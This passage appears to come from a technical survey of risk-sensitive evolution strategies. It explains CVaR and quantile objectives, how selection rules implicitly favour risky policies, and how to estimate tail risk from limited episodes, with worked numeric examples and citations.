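A policy that always returns −8 has a better CVaR than the robot, yet the robot has the higher average fitness. Adding more candidates doesn't correct this, because the bias doesn't depend on the number of candidates. Running more episodes per candidate corrects it, and with 100 episodes the robot's average fitness is lowered to −9.96.

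We can also write down exactly what the search climbs for a given N. Let q(u) be the u-quantile of a candidate's return. If k is a whole number, the expected fitness is

$$E[F] = \int_0^1 w(u)\,q(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(B \le k-1),$$

where B is the number of successes in N − 1 independent trials that each succeed with probability u. CVaR itself gives weight 1/α to every quantile up to α and no weight to the rest. The sample version replaces this sharp cutoff with a gradual one. With ten episodes at α = 0.1, 35 per cent of the weight lies outside the worst tenth of outcomes, and with 100 episodes 12 per cent does.

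### Search for the threshold as well

The bias comes from choosing z after seeing the returns. If the search instead carries z along as one more parameter, it can score a single episode by

$$F = z - \frac{(z - R)_+}{\alpha}.$$

For a fixed policy and a fixed z, the expected score is the expression inside Rockafellar and Uryasev's maximum. It therefore never exceeds the policy's CVaR, and it equals the CVaR when z is the policy's VaR. The steps are:

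1. Draw a perturbation $\epsilon_i$ for the policy and a separate number $\delta_i$ for the threshold.
2. Run the policy $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$ for one episode and score its return with the threshold $z + \tau\delta_i$, where τ sets the size of the threshold's perturbation.
3. Update θ as usual, and update the threshold in the same way: $z \leftarrow z + \eta_z\,\frac{1}{n\tau}\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i$.

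Both updates are weighted sums of scores, so randomness within episodes averages out as it does for ordinary returns. A single episode per candidate gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the mean score.

Here is one update with α = 0.2, so each point of shortfall incurs a penalty of 5. The policy has a single parameter θ = 1 with σ = 0.1, and the threshold is z = 4 with τ = 1.

| Candidate | ε | δ | Policy parameter | Threshold | Return | Score |
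|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 − 5 × 2.5 = −8 |
| B | −1 | −0.5 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.5 | −1 | 1.05 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| D | −0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 | 4 | 5 − 5 × 1 = 0 |

The estimated slopes are

$$\frac{-8(1) + 3.5(-1) + 3(0.5) + 0(-0.5)}{4 \times 0.1} = -25 \quad\text{for } \theta,$$

$$\frac{-8(0.5) + 3.5(-0.5) + 3(-1) + 0(1)}{4 \times 1} = -2.19 \quad\text{for } z.$$

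With step sizes of 0.001 and 0.1, θ moves to 0.975 and z to 3.78. The threshold falls because half of the episodes had returns below their thresholds, when only a fifth should.

Candidate C had the best return but scored less than B, only because its threshold happened to be lower. Perturbing z thus adds noise to the policy's update, and the search doesn't need to perturb it. The slope of the expected score in z is 1 − P(R < z)/α, which the search can estimate by counting the returns below z. One of the four returns is below 4, so the estimate is 1 − 0.25/0.2 = −0.25. If we rescore all four episodes with z = 4, the slope for θ is still −25.

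*Risk averse constrained blackbox optimization under mixed aleatory/epistemic uncertainties* (Audet, Bigeon and colleagues, 2023) uses the version that perturbs both. Its algorithm minimises an objective while keeping the CVaR of other outputs below a limit. It estimates a gradient from two noisy evaluations, regardless of the number of variables. It updates the threshold on a faster schedule than the design variables, so that the threshold nearly reaches the VaR of the current design before the design changes much. On four engineering problems with three to seven variables, at least 95 of 100 runs ended at a design that met every constraint with probability above 0.99.

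#### Ranks and z-scores

Rank shaping breaks this method. With α = 0.1 and z = 0, the delivery robot scores −200 when it falls and 0 otherwise, an average of −10. A slow policy that always returns −0.5 scores −5. The slow policy has a better average score and a far better CVaR (−0.5 against −10). But the robot scores higher in 95 per cent of comparisons, so an update based on ranks moves towards the robot's policy.

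The z-scores that Qiu and colleagues use are safer, but they also cause problems when failures are rare. Subtracting the group's mean is harmless, but one terrible score makes the group's standard deviation, which every score is divided by, much larger. Among 30 candidates, no z-score can exceed about 5.4 in absolute value, whether the worst score was −200 or −20,000. Dividing by a standard deviation averaged over many past generations avoids most of this, because one bad episode barely changes the divisor.

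#### A threshold that starts too low

Searching for z can also get stuck, as described earlier for the two-reward task. If the threshold starts between 2 and 8, the search settles on "always safe". The objective is then flat with respect to the threshold, so the CVaR stays at 2 instead of reaching 3. Averaging each candidate's worst episodes avoids this problem, given enough episodes.

It helps to start with the threshold z above every possible return, so that the search begins by maximising the mean and becomes risk-averse as z falls. Audet and colleagues get a similar effect by starting at the mean and tightening the risk level step by step. Zhu and colleagues tighten it as the gradient shrinks, mainly to save samples, since a mild level needs fewer.

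*Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) shows that if returns lie between −U and U, moving from level $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_2$ changes CVaR by at most $U\,|1/\alpha_1 - 1/\alpha_2|$. Going from 1.00 to 0.99 therefore changes it by at most about 0.01U, while the same-sized step from 0.11 to 0.10 can change it by up to about 0.91U. This suggests that equal steps in 1/α are safer than equal steps in α, because they keep the bound the same for every step.

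### Take the tail of the whole population

Instead of adjusting z gradually, the search can read it off the current population:

1. Run every candidate for one or more episodes and pool all M returns.
2. Set $\hat v$ to the α-quantile of the pool.
3. Move away from the perturbations that produced returns below it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{\alpha M \sigma}\sum_{R_j < \hat v} (\hat v - R_j)\,\epsilon_j.$$

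This adapts a formula from Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. They show that the gradient of CVaR is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = E\big[\nabla_\theta \log f \times (R - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)\;\big|\;R \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big],$$

where f is the probability of whatever random choices depend on θ. In their setting, those are the policy's actions, so the algorithm has to record every action and differentiate its log-probability. In an evolution strategy the random choice is the perturbed parameter vector. Its log-density has gradient ε/σ, which the search already knows, so it needs nothing from the episode except the return.

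In ordinary policy gradients, subtracting any constant from the return doesn't change the expected update, but Tamar and colleagues prove that failing to subtract VaR here gives the wrong gradient even with unlimited data. For example, if every return is positive, using the raw returns of the worst episodes as weights would pull θ towards the perturbations that produced them.

#### The CVaR of a mixture

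The pool contains episodes from many policies, so its tail is the tail of a mixture: pick a candidate at random, then run it. The update climbs the CVaR of that mixture, which can't exceed the average of the candidates' own CVaRs. Writing $V_i(z)$ for candidate i's expected score at threshold z, we have

$$\max_z \frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i(z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_z V_i(z).$$

On the left, one threshold has to serve everyone. On the right, each candidate gets the threshold that suits it best.

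Suppose half of the candidates behave like the delivery robot, with a CVaR of −10 at α = 0.1, and half always return 4. The average of their CVaRs is −3. In the mixture of their returns, falls have probability 0.025 and late arrivals 0.075. Together these make up exactly the worst tenth, so the CVaR of the mixture is −5.

Searching for a shared threshold leads to the same objective if the threshold's perturbations are small. In this example, a shared threshold of 0 is optimal, and the candidates that always return 4 score only 0. The weights in the pooled update are the single-episode scores with z set to $\hat v$, apart from a constant that averages out. Unlike the search, sorting the pool finds the threshold at once, but it introduces a small bias when the pool is small.

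Both methods therefore penalise differences between candidates as well as bad luck within episodes. Suppose luck gives returns a standard deviation of 3, and differences between candidates independently contribute a standard deviation of 4. The total standard deviation is then 5. For normal distributions at α = 0.1, CVaR is 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, so the penalty is 8.8 instead of the 5.3 warranted by luck alone. If the standard deviation between candidates is only 0.6, the penalty is 5.4, so including their differences hardly matters.

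The extra penalty steers the search towards regions where small changes to the weights make little difference. That is useful if the weights will later be rounded to save memory, but otherwise it can reduce actual performance. Reducing σ shrinks the penalty, but it also shrinks the differences between candidates, which the search relies on. Averaging each candidate's own worst episodes avoids the penalty, but it needs several episodes per candidate. Whichever method produces the final θ, its CVaR should be estimated from new episodes run with the unperturbed θ.

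### What researchers have proved

#### Convergence rates for smooth risk measures

The clearest convergence rates cover distortion risk measures. These apply a function g to the probability of exceeding each return and then take the mean of the altered distribution:

$$\rho_g(R) = \int_{-\infty}^0 \big(g(P(R > x)) - 1\big)\,dx + \int_0^\infty g(P(R > x))\,dx.$$

The function g rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1, and g(s) = s gives the ordinary mean. In the 2022 paper, Vijayan and Prashanth estimate the measure for pairs of perturbed policies, as in the per-candidate method above. After K updates, the expected squared length of the gradient is at most of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the search approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may be a local optimum or a saddle point.

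The theorem requires g to have bounded first and second derivatives. CVaR's g has a corner, which violates this condition, and the paper leaves CVaR to future work, suggesting a smooth approximation. Averaging the worst k of N episodes already provides one. The weights w(u) fall gradually, so for any fixed N the quantity the search optimises meets the condition. The maximum second derivative grows roughly as the square root of N, so the guarantee weakens as the approximation to CVaR improves.

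Anyone applying these papers to returns should check whether g is concave or convex. The example functions that Vijayan and Prashanth list are all concave, which suits losses. When applied to returns, a concave g gives the best outcomes the most weight, so maximising the measure favours risk. For example, with $g(s) = 1 - (1-s)^2$, the measure is the expected value of the better return from two independent episodes. Replacing g(s) with 1 − g(1 − s), which here equals $s^2$, gives the expected value of the worse return instead.

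The bound is also far too loose to explain success with large networks. Each update uses $\sqrt{K}$ pairs of perturbed policies with $\sqrt{K}$ episodes per policy, or 2K episodes in total. The bound contains the square of the number of parameters, which is $10^{12}$ for a million parameters, so K would have to be around $10^{24}$ just to cancel that factor.

Methods that can differentiate the policy's action probabilities have better guarantees. *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (Vijayan and Prashanth, 2021) gives a method that reaches the same $1/\sqrt{K}$ rate with only about $\sqrt{K}$ episodes per update. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) proves that the number of episodes its gradient estimate needs grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters.

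#### Prospect theory

Lepel and Barakat's objective comes from cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people judge gambles. The theory measures gains and losses from a reference point, applies a separate utility function to each, and distorts their probabilities, typically overweighting rare events.

*Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) was the first paper to optimise this objective in reinforcement learning, and it used only returns. It estimates the objective by sorting and weighting the returns from a batch of episodes. The estimates then go to simultaneous perturbation, a close relative of evolution strategies that changes all parameters at once and compares two opposite perturbations. Because the estimates are biased, the batches have to grow during the search so that the bias shrinks before it can mislead the search. A later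 version, *Stochastic optimization in a cumulative prospect theory framework* (Jie, Prashanth and colleagues), adds an algorithm that doesn't use gradients.

The estimation result covers CVaR, whose weighting function g has a slope of at most 1/α. Halving the error for CVaR therefore takes four times as many episodes, as it does for a mean. The weighting functions that fit human choices are steeper near zero, which makes estimation harder. If a function behaves like the square root there, halving the error can take 16 times as many episodes.

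The optimisation result is weaker. It guarantees eventual convergence but gives no rate. According to Vijayan and Prashanth, it also requires the objective to be three times continuously differentiable in the policy's parameters, which is hard to check in practice.

#### CVaR itself

Several results do apply to CVaR, but under conditions that a neural network seldom meets. *Risk-Averse Learning with Non-Stationary Distributions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies costs whose distribution drifts, as a delivery robot's costs might when its wheels wear. In each round, the algorithm tries one perturbed decision several times, estimates its CVaR and takes a step. It restarts at regular intervals to limit the influence of old data. With enough samples, its total shortfall against the best decision in every round grows at most like $T^{4/5} V^{1/5}$, where T is the number of rounds and V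 measures the total drift. The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero if V grows more slowly than T. The 2025 paper by Wang, Wang and Johansson also lets the risk level change over time.

Both papers assume that the cost is convex in the decision, but the return of a neural network is not concave in its weights. The 2025 analysis also assumes that the cost has a probability density above some positive minimum across its whole range. The delivery robot doesn't meet that condition because it never earns a return between −20 and 0.

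Such a condition is needed because a quantile is hard to locate where there is little probability. CVaR is less sensitive to this problem. *Risk-averse learning with delayed feedback* (2024) bounds the error in CVaR by 2U/α times the largest gap between the estimated and true cumulative probabilities. At α = 0.1, a gap of 0.01 can shift CVaR by at most 0.2U, whatever the shape of the distribution.

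Tamar and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum without requiring convexity. Their proof assumes that returns are continuous, that the gradient of CVaR exists and changes continuously with θ, and that the number of episodes per update grows. The growth can be slow. With steps proportional to 1/i, $(\log i)^4$ episodes at update i are enough, or about 2,300 at the thousandth update. For rewards that take only a few values, they suggest adding a tiny amount of smooth noise to the return.

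For the search that includes a threshold, Audet and colleagues prove almost sure convergence to a local solution of the smoothed problem, provided the search gets close enough to that solution. In the notation used here, smoothing changes the CVaR by at most

$$\frac{L\sigma\sqrt{d} + \tau}{\alpha},$$

where d is the number of parameters and L limits how fast the return changes with them. This is reassuring for a design with seven variables. For a million parameters with σ = 0.02 and α = 0.1, the first term alone is 200L.

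Guarantees of finding the global optimum are available only for very small problems. Torossian, Garivier and Picheny (2019), in *X-Armed Bandits*, divide the search space into cells, sample the centre of the most promising cell and split it once they know its value well enough. Their method works for both CVaR and VaR, even if the function is discontinuous away from its maximum. But halving a cell along each of its $D$ dimensions creates $2^D$ smaller cells, or 1,024 for a controller with ten parameters.

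#### What still holds for a deep network

A weaker guarantee holds without convexity, continuous returns or a smooth policy. If the fitness always lies between −B and B, the Gaussian perturbations make its average a smooth function of θ, with curvature at most $B/\sigma^2$ in any direction. Standard results for stochastic gradient methods then guarantee convergence to a stationary point of this blurred objective, if σ stays fixed and the step sizes shrink suitably. This applies to the average of each candidate's worst episodes if N is fixed, and to the threshold search if z is also perturbed and kept within bounds. However, the stationary point may be poor, and the blurred objective may be far from the CVaR of the unperturbed policy.

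### Other static risk measures

The same methods work for many other static measures. Some need only a different formula for the fitness.

| Measure | Fitness from N episodes | Score for one episode |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | Mean of the lowest αN returns | $z - (z-R)_+/\alpha$ |
| Half mean, half CVaR | Average of the sample mean and the CVaR estimate | $\frac12 R + \frac12\big(z - (z-R)_+/\alpha\big)$ |
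| VaR at level α | The return at position αN from the bottom, rounded up | None |
| Mean minus λ times variance | Sample mean minus λ times sample variance | $R - \lambda(R - c)^2$, searching for c as well |

The second row is an example of a spectral risk measure, a weighted average of quantiles in which worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones. Any such measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. To score single episodes, the search can keep one threshold for each level and add up the weighted scores. With N episodes per candidate, it sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the i-th the weight $g(1 - \frac{i-1}{N}) - g(1 - \frac{i}{N})$, where g is convex. With $g(s) = s^{10}$, the measure is the expected worst return of ten episodes. The lowest of ten returns is an unbiased estimate of this measure, so a designer who accepts it in place of CVaR at 0.1 can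 use that return as the fitness and remove the bias without running more episodes.

VaR has no single-episode score of this kind. If a measure is the maximum, over some extra number, of an expected score, its value for a mixture of two policies is at most the weighted average of its values for each policy. The VaR of a mixture can exceed that average. For example, suppose one policy always returns 10 and another always returns 0. A mixture that uses the first with probability 0.6 and the second otherwise has a VaR of 10 at level 0.5, while the weighted average of the two policies' VaRs is 6.

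Pooling still works for VaR. A step in Tamar and colleagues' proof shows that the gradient of a quantile v points in the direction that most reduces the probability of returns at or below v. The search can therefore score each episode 1 if its return is above the pool's quantile and 0 otherwise. This discards the size of every failure, as VaR does.

For mean minus variance, two episodes per candidate are enough for an unbiased fitness:

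$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{2} - \lambda\,\frac{(R_1 - R_2)^2}{2}.$$

The single-episode score in the table is also unbiased for fixed c, and its expectation is highest when c equals the mean return. Vijayan and Prashanth's 2022 convergence theorem applies directly to this measure because the measure has no corner like CVaR's. Its drawback, which Majumdar and Pavone pointed out for costs, is that it can penalise a policy for doing better in some situations.

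As with CVaR, a policy for any of these measures needs to see only the state, the running return and the time. Lepel and Barakat prove this for tasks where the state and action determine each reward. Randomising brings no advantage for CVaR, other spectral measures, VaR or mean minus variance, because a mixture of policies never scores above the best policy in it. Under prospect theory, a randomised policy can score higher than any deterministic one, so a network evolved for that objective should be able to choose its actions at random.

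## What selection on noisy returns optimises by default

Many evolutionary searches use the return of a single episode as the fitness, without any risk measure. The rule that turns those returns into an update can still favour risky or cautious policies. Searches that keep only the top scorers tend to favour risky policies, because a risky policy that gets lucky outscores a reliable one.

### Keeping the top tenth

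Suppose half of the candidates always return 5. The other half return 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Each candidate runs for one episode, and the search keeps the tenth with the highest returns.

The gamblers that win make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the population, and they all outscore the reliable candidates. They fill the elite exactly, so the next generation consists entirely of gamblers. Gamblers have a mean return of 2 and a CVaR at level 0.2 of 0, whereas both values are 5 for the reliable candidates.

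The size of the losses doesn't affect which candidates the search keeps. If a lost gamble returned −1,000, the gamblers' mean would be −798 and the search would still keep the same candidates. It would also keep them if the reliable candidates returned 9.9. The gamblers' share of the population doubles every generation until their wins fill the elite, so even if they start as one candidate in a thousand, they become the whole population within ten generations.

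A larger elite reverses the result. If the search keeps the best 30 per cent, the gamblers' share shrinks by a third each generation. The reversal happens at an elite of 20 per cent, which equals the gamble's chance of winning.

### Why a cutoff maximises a quantile

Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011), in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, prove the general result for an infinite population with a finite number of candidate types and no mutation. Let $w_i$ be the share of type i, and let $G_i(x)$ be the probability that it scores at least x in one episode. A search that keeps the top share θ has a cutoff c that satisfies $\sum_i w_i G_i(c) = \theta$, and the new shares are

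$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,G_i(c)}{\theta}.$$

A type therefore grows if its chance of reaching the cutoff is greater than θ, meaning that its own (1 − θ)-quantile lies above the cutoff. As such types spread, the cutoff rises and eventually passes the second-highest (1 − θ)-quantile among the types. From then on, only the type with the highest quantile can grow.

Keeping the top share θ thus maximises VaR at level 1 − θ. Keeping the top tenth, for example, maximises VaR at level 0.9, the return that separates the luckiest tenth of episodes from the rest. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) show in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that the cross-entropy method also maximises this quantile, because it refits its sampling distribution to the top-scoring share of candidates.

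A designer could use this by keeping the best 90 per cent, which targets VaR at 0.1. But the favoured type's share could then grow by at most 11 per cent per generation, compared with up to tenfold when the search keeps the top tenth. Selection would also not depend on how bad the worst tenth of outcomes are, because VaR does not measure this.

#### A dice game

The 2011 paper tests the theory on a game called Die4. The player rolls a die as often as they like and adds up the rolls, but a 4 ends the game with a score of 0. Each candidate is a target between 1 and 64, and the player stops on reaching it. The table gives the target the theory predicts for each selection rule. The chances and mean scores follow from the rules of the game.

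| Selection rule | Predicted target | Chance of reaching it | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top tenth | 42 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| Keep the top half | 11 | 0.52 | 6.5 |
| Copy in proportion to score | 17 or 18 | 0.38 or 0.36 | 7.0 |

The first target is the highest score that a player reaches in at least a tenth of games, and the second is the highest reached in at least half. Keeping the top tenth therefore leads to a player who scores nothing in nine games out of ten and whose mean score is more than a third below the best possible.

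In the simulations, the top-half rule settled on its predicted target in the vast majority of runs with a population of 200. The top-tenth rule needed more than 1,000 candidates to do the same, and its results were very noisy with fewer than 400. The bias can still affect small populations. In a simpler version with 100 candidates and only the targets 10, 16 and 22, keeping the top tenth consistently led to 22, while keeping the top half led to 10.

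#### Restoring the mean

The third rule in the table, proportional selection, copies each candidate with a probability proportional to its score. If type i has mean score $v_i$, its share becomes

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i v_i}{\sum_j w_j v_j},$$

so the type with the highest mean takes over. In the first example, the reliable candidates' share rises from one half to 5/7 after one generation and 25/29 after two.

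The 2013 paper applies this idea to the cross-entropy method in a variant called Proportional CE, which replaces the cutoff with weights based on the scores and so optimises the expected return. In tests on variants of established noisy problems, Proportional CE could replace the standard method and sometimes found better solutions. Goschin (2014), in *Stochastic dilemmas*, supports a formal proof of the quantile result with experiments in planning and reinforcement learning.

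Proportional selection requires scores that are never negative. Adding a constant to every score solves this but slows the search. With 100 added, the reliable candidates in the first example have an average score of 105 and the gamblers 102, so selection favours the reliable candidates only slightly.

Selection on transformed scores maximises the mean of the transformed scores. The single-episode CVaR score from the previous section therefore also works with proportional selection, provided we add a constant to make it positive.

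### Raw returns, ranks and CMA-ES

A plain evolution strategy weights candidates by their raw returns, so it optimises the mean return. Rank-based weights can change this objective even if the search discards no candidates.

With centred ranks, a candidate's expected weight depends on how often it beats a randomly chosen rival. The reliable candidates beat the gamblers 80 per cent of the time, so centred ranks favour them. But they would also favour a policy that returns 6 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise over one that always returns 5. The first policy wins nine comparisons out of ten, although its mean return is −4.6.

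Comparisons of this kind may not produce a consistent winner. Goschin and colleagues show this for tournament selection, which draws two candidates at random and copies the one with the higher score. In Die4, a target of 16 beats a target of 10 with probability 0.535, 10 beats 22 with probability 0.548, and 22 beats 16 with probability 0.504. In an infinite population, each target's share rises and falls in turn. Centred ranks depend on the same pairwise probabilities, so they don't define a fixed objective either.

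By default, CMA-ES gives the i-th best of λ candidates a weight proportional to $\ln((\lambda+1)/2) - \ln i$ and ignores the worse half. The next table shows how much of the total weight goes to the gamblers in the first example, assuming a large population.

| How the search weights candidates | Gamblers' share of the weight |
|---|---|
| In proportion to return | 29% |
| Equally over the best half | 20% |
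| Falling linearly to zero over the best half | 36% |
| CMA-ES default over the best half | 52% |
| Equally over the best tenth | 100% |

The gamblers make up half of the population, so the search moves towards gambling if they receive more than 50 per cent of the weight. CMA-ES's default weights give them slightly more than that, even though the reliable candidates have a mean return two and a half times as high. Weights that decline linearly over the same top-ranked half of the population do not, so small implementation choices can decide which policy wins.

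*Robust Black-Box Optimization for Stochastic Search and Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Hüttenrauch and Neumann, 2024) criticises using ranks in the cross-entropy method, CMA-ES and natural evolution strategies for this reason. Its method instead fits a quadratic function to the noisy returns to estimate the expected return around the current parameters, then shifts the search distribution towards higher estimated returns, limiting how far it moves in each update. The method clearly outperformed rank-based methods on simulated robot tasks and was comparable to the best existing methods on standard benchmark functions. It suits small controllers better than large networks, because a quadratic in a million parameters has about 500 billion coefficients.

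### When running candidates again helps

Ranking candidates by single episodes still favours higher mean returns if the noise around the mean has the same distribution for every candidate. A higher mean then raises every quantile by the same amount, so the candidate with the best mean is also the best at any cutoff. *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (Uchida, Nishihara and Shirakawa, 2024) proves this for normally distributed noise added to the score. It also proves that this can fail when the noise multiplies the score, because the amount of noise then differs between candidates.

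For normally distributed returns, keeping the top tenth maximises the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. A policy with mean 3 and standard deviation 3 scores 6.8 on this measure and beats a policy with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, which scores 6.3.

The remedy is to run each candidate several times and rank the averages. In the first example, the gamblers make up the whole elite with one episode per candidate, 29 per cent of it with five, and 6 per cent with ten.

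Adding more candidates does not replace running more episodes per candidate. Halim, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation*, contrast two ways of using 1,024 episodes, running 1,024 candidates once each or 4 candidates 256 times each. The first approach relies on averaging out luck across similar candidates. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) points out that this resembles repeated evaluation. The resemblance no longer holds when some policies are riskier than others. In Die4, a larger population made the top-tenth rule settle more reliably on 42, which is not the target with the best mean.

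Averaging returns makes the mean the objective again, which isn't necessarily what the designer wants. If the objective is CVaR, the search should rank candidates by estimated CVaR instead.

#### How many times to run each candidate

Running every candidate many times takes a lot of computation, so several methods adjust the number of runs during the search. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how Heidrich-Meisner extended CMA-ES with statistical races, which test candidates until their ranks are reliable. In *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, Dinu and Bonet-Monroig (2024) derive a formula for the best number of repeats from the noise level and a limit on how sharply the function's slope can change. They assume normal noise that is the same everywhere. Under such noise, ranking doesn't change which candidate is best,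 so repeats make the search more accurate but aren't needed to correct its objective.

Uchida and colleagues also deal with noise that varies between candidates. Their method, RA-CMA-ES, has these steps:

1. Run every candidate the same number of times and split its scores into two halves.
2. Compute one update from the first halves and another from the second halves.
3. If the two updates agree poorly, increase the number of repeats. If they agree well, reduce it.

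The tests of RA-CMA-ES used eight functions of ten variables, with 20 runs per setting. Under the strongest multiplicative noise, RA-CMA-ES and an older method that also repeats evaluations still made progress. RA-CMA-ES often finished ahead of the older method but did much worse on one function. Under additive noise, it was competitive with methods that instead adapt the population size or the learning rate, which sets how much of each computed update the search applies.

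Halim and colleagues give more episodes to promising candidates. Their method runs each candidate a few times and compares every pair with Welch's t-test, which tests whether two means differ without assuming equal variances. It ranks candidates first by how many comparisons they clearly win and then by how many they tie. It keeps sampling until the ranking is reliable enough or the budget runs out, and it caps each candidate's runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its scores so far. The method improved both CMA-ES and a genetic algorithm on test problems, including ones with uneven noise, and on simulated chemistry problems.

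The budget rule could give a policy too few episodes to reveal rare failures. Suppose a policy returns 10 in 95 per cent of episodes and −20 in the rest. In 60 per cent of ten-episode samples, every return would be 10, so the standard deviation would be zero and the rule would not run the policy again. The t-test also compares means and assumes roughly normal noise. Halim and colleagues allow other tests, so a designer could use one that compares CVaR and set a minimum number of episodes for every candidate.

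### Tolerance to changed weights is not safety

Evolution strategies also favour parameters that still work after small random changes, which can look like caution. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2018), Lehman and colleagues perturbed the weights of trained walking controllers and found that the controllers from an evolution strategy held up better than those from a genetic algorithm or a policy-gradient method.

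The preference comes from averaging over perturbed candidates. Let J(θ) be the mean return of a policy with parameters θ. If J is smooth and σ is small, a plain evolution strategy maximises approximately

$$E[J(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)] \approx J(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta_k^2}.$$

The second derivatives are strongly negative at a narrow peak, so the last term lowers the peak's value more than a broad plateau's. But neither term measures how widely a single policy's returns vary, because J is already an average over luck.

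Suppose policy A always returns 8, but its perturbed copies return 3 on average. Policy B returns 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise, and its perturbed copies have the same return distribution. The evolution strategy scores A at 3 and B at 6, so it favours B. But when the weights are no longer perturbed after the search, A has a CVaR of 8 at level 0.2, while B has a CVaR of −10.

Testing a policy for one kind of robustness therefore reveals little about the other. Perturbing the weights shows whether the policy tolerates rounding or small storage errors. To measure its outcome risk, the designer has to run many episodes with fixed weights and different random events.

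### Seeking risk on purpose

Sometimes a designer wants the gamble. If a language model can attempt a mathematics problem many times and a checker discards the wrong answers, one correct attempt is enough. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore trains with the objective

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log E[\exp(\beta R)], \qquad \beta > 0,$$

which is close to the mean reward for small β and approaches the best possible reward as β grows.

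If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the model succeeds with probability p, this equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + p(e^\beta - 1))$. The slope is steepest when p is small, so training puts more weight on problems that the model rarely solves. At β = 2, a small increase in p counts about six times as much when p is 0.01 as when it is 0.9. In experiments on mathematics benchmarks, this weighting improved the chance of at least one success in several attempts without reducing the success rate of single attempts.

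In that setting, a wrong answer only wastes computation, whereas when a delivery robot takes a risk and fails, nobody can discard the episode and keep the best one.

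## Estimating the tail from a limited number of episodes

A search that scores candidates by CVaR has to estimate it from each candidate's episodes, and only a fraction α of those fall in the tail. At α = 0.05, a hundred episodes give five tail outcomes. With so few, a dangerous candidate can look safe because its rare failures have not yet occurred in the sample.

### How noisy is the estimate?

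Suppose we run a candidate for N episodes and average the worst αN returns. When N is large, the variance of that average is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \text{tail}) + (1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha N},$$

where the tail is the worst share α of outcomes.

This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's target form of CVaR. With the target at VaR, the estimate is VaR minus 1/α times the average shortfall, so its variance is $\mathrm{Var}[(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha - R)_+]/(\alpha^2 N)$. Since the shortfall is zero outside the tail, this variance expands to the formula above. The error in the estimated VaR has little effect on the estimate, because the target form is flat at its maximum.

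The denominator αN is the expected number of tail episodes, and Var(R | tail)/(αN) is the usual variance of a mean over that many outcomes. The rest of the variance arises because the number of episodes below the true VaR is random. Each extra such episode lowers the estimate by (VaR − CVaR)/(αN) on average, and their number has variance α(1 − α)N. Multiplying that variance by the square of that reduction gives the other part of the formula.

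For normally distributed returns, estimating CVaR at level 0.05 takes about six times as many episodes as estimating the mean to the same accuracy, and estimating it at level 0.01 takes about 21 times as many. CVaR is much harder to estimate when the lowest returns come from rare disasters.

### A crash that hasn't happened yet

Suppose every candidate returns 100, except for a 1 per cent chance of a crash that returns −1,000. At α = 0.05, the tail consists of all the crashes and enough normal episodes to fill the other 4 per cent:

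$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05} = \frac{0.01 \times (-1000) + 0.04 \times 100}{0.05} = -120.$$

VaR is 100. One tail outcome in five is a crash, so Var(R | tail) is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,100², or 193,600. The other part of the numerator is 0.95 × 220², or 45,980. The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore 219 with 100 episodes and 98 with 500. Reducing it to 20 takes about 12,000 episodes, whereas estimating the mean return with the same accuracy takes 30.

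With 100 episodes, the score is the mean of the five lowest returns, so each crash lowers it by 220 until all five returns come from crashes.

| Crashes in 100 episodes | Estimated CVaR | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 37% |
| 1 | −120 | 37% |
| 2 | −340 | 18% |
| 3 or more | −560 or lower | 8% |

In a population of 50, about 18 candidates show no crash and score 100. They are no safer than the rest, but selection favours them.

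This can make the search choose the wrong policy. Suppose that half of the 50 candidates are instead cautious and always return 80, so their CVaR is 80, compared with −120 for the crash-prone candidates. About nine of the 25 crash-prone candidates will show no crash and outrank every cautious one, so a search that keeps the top five will usually keep only crash-prone candidates. Weighting candidates by their raw CVaR estimates avoids this, because the estimates for lucky and unlucky crash-prone candidates average about −120, but the problem returns if the search saves the best-scoring candidate found so far.

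### Test the winners again

With 500 episodes per candidate, only 0.7 per cent of crash-prone candidates show no crash, which in a population of 50 is one candidate in every three generations. The top score is still too high. Each crash now lowers the score by 44, and there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of 50 crash-prone candidates crashes no more than once. That candidate scores at least 56, although its true CVaR is −120.

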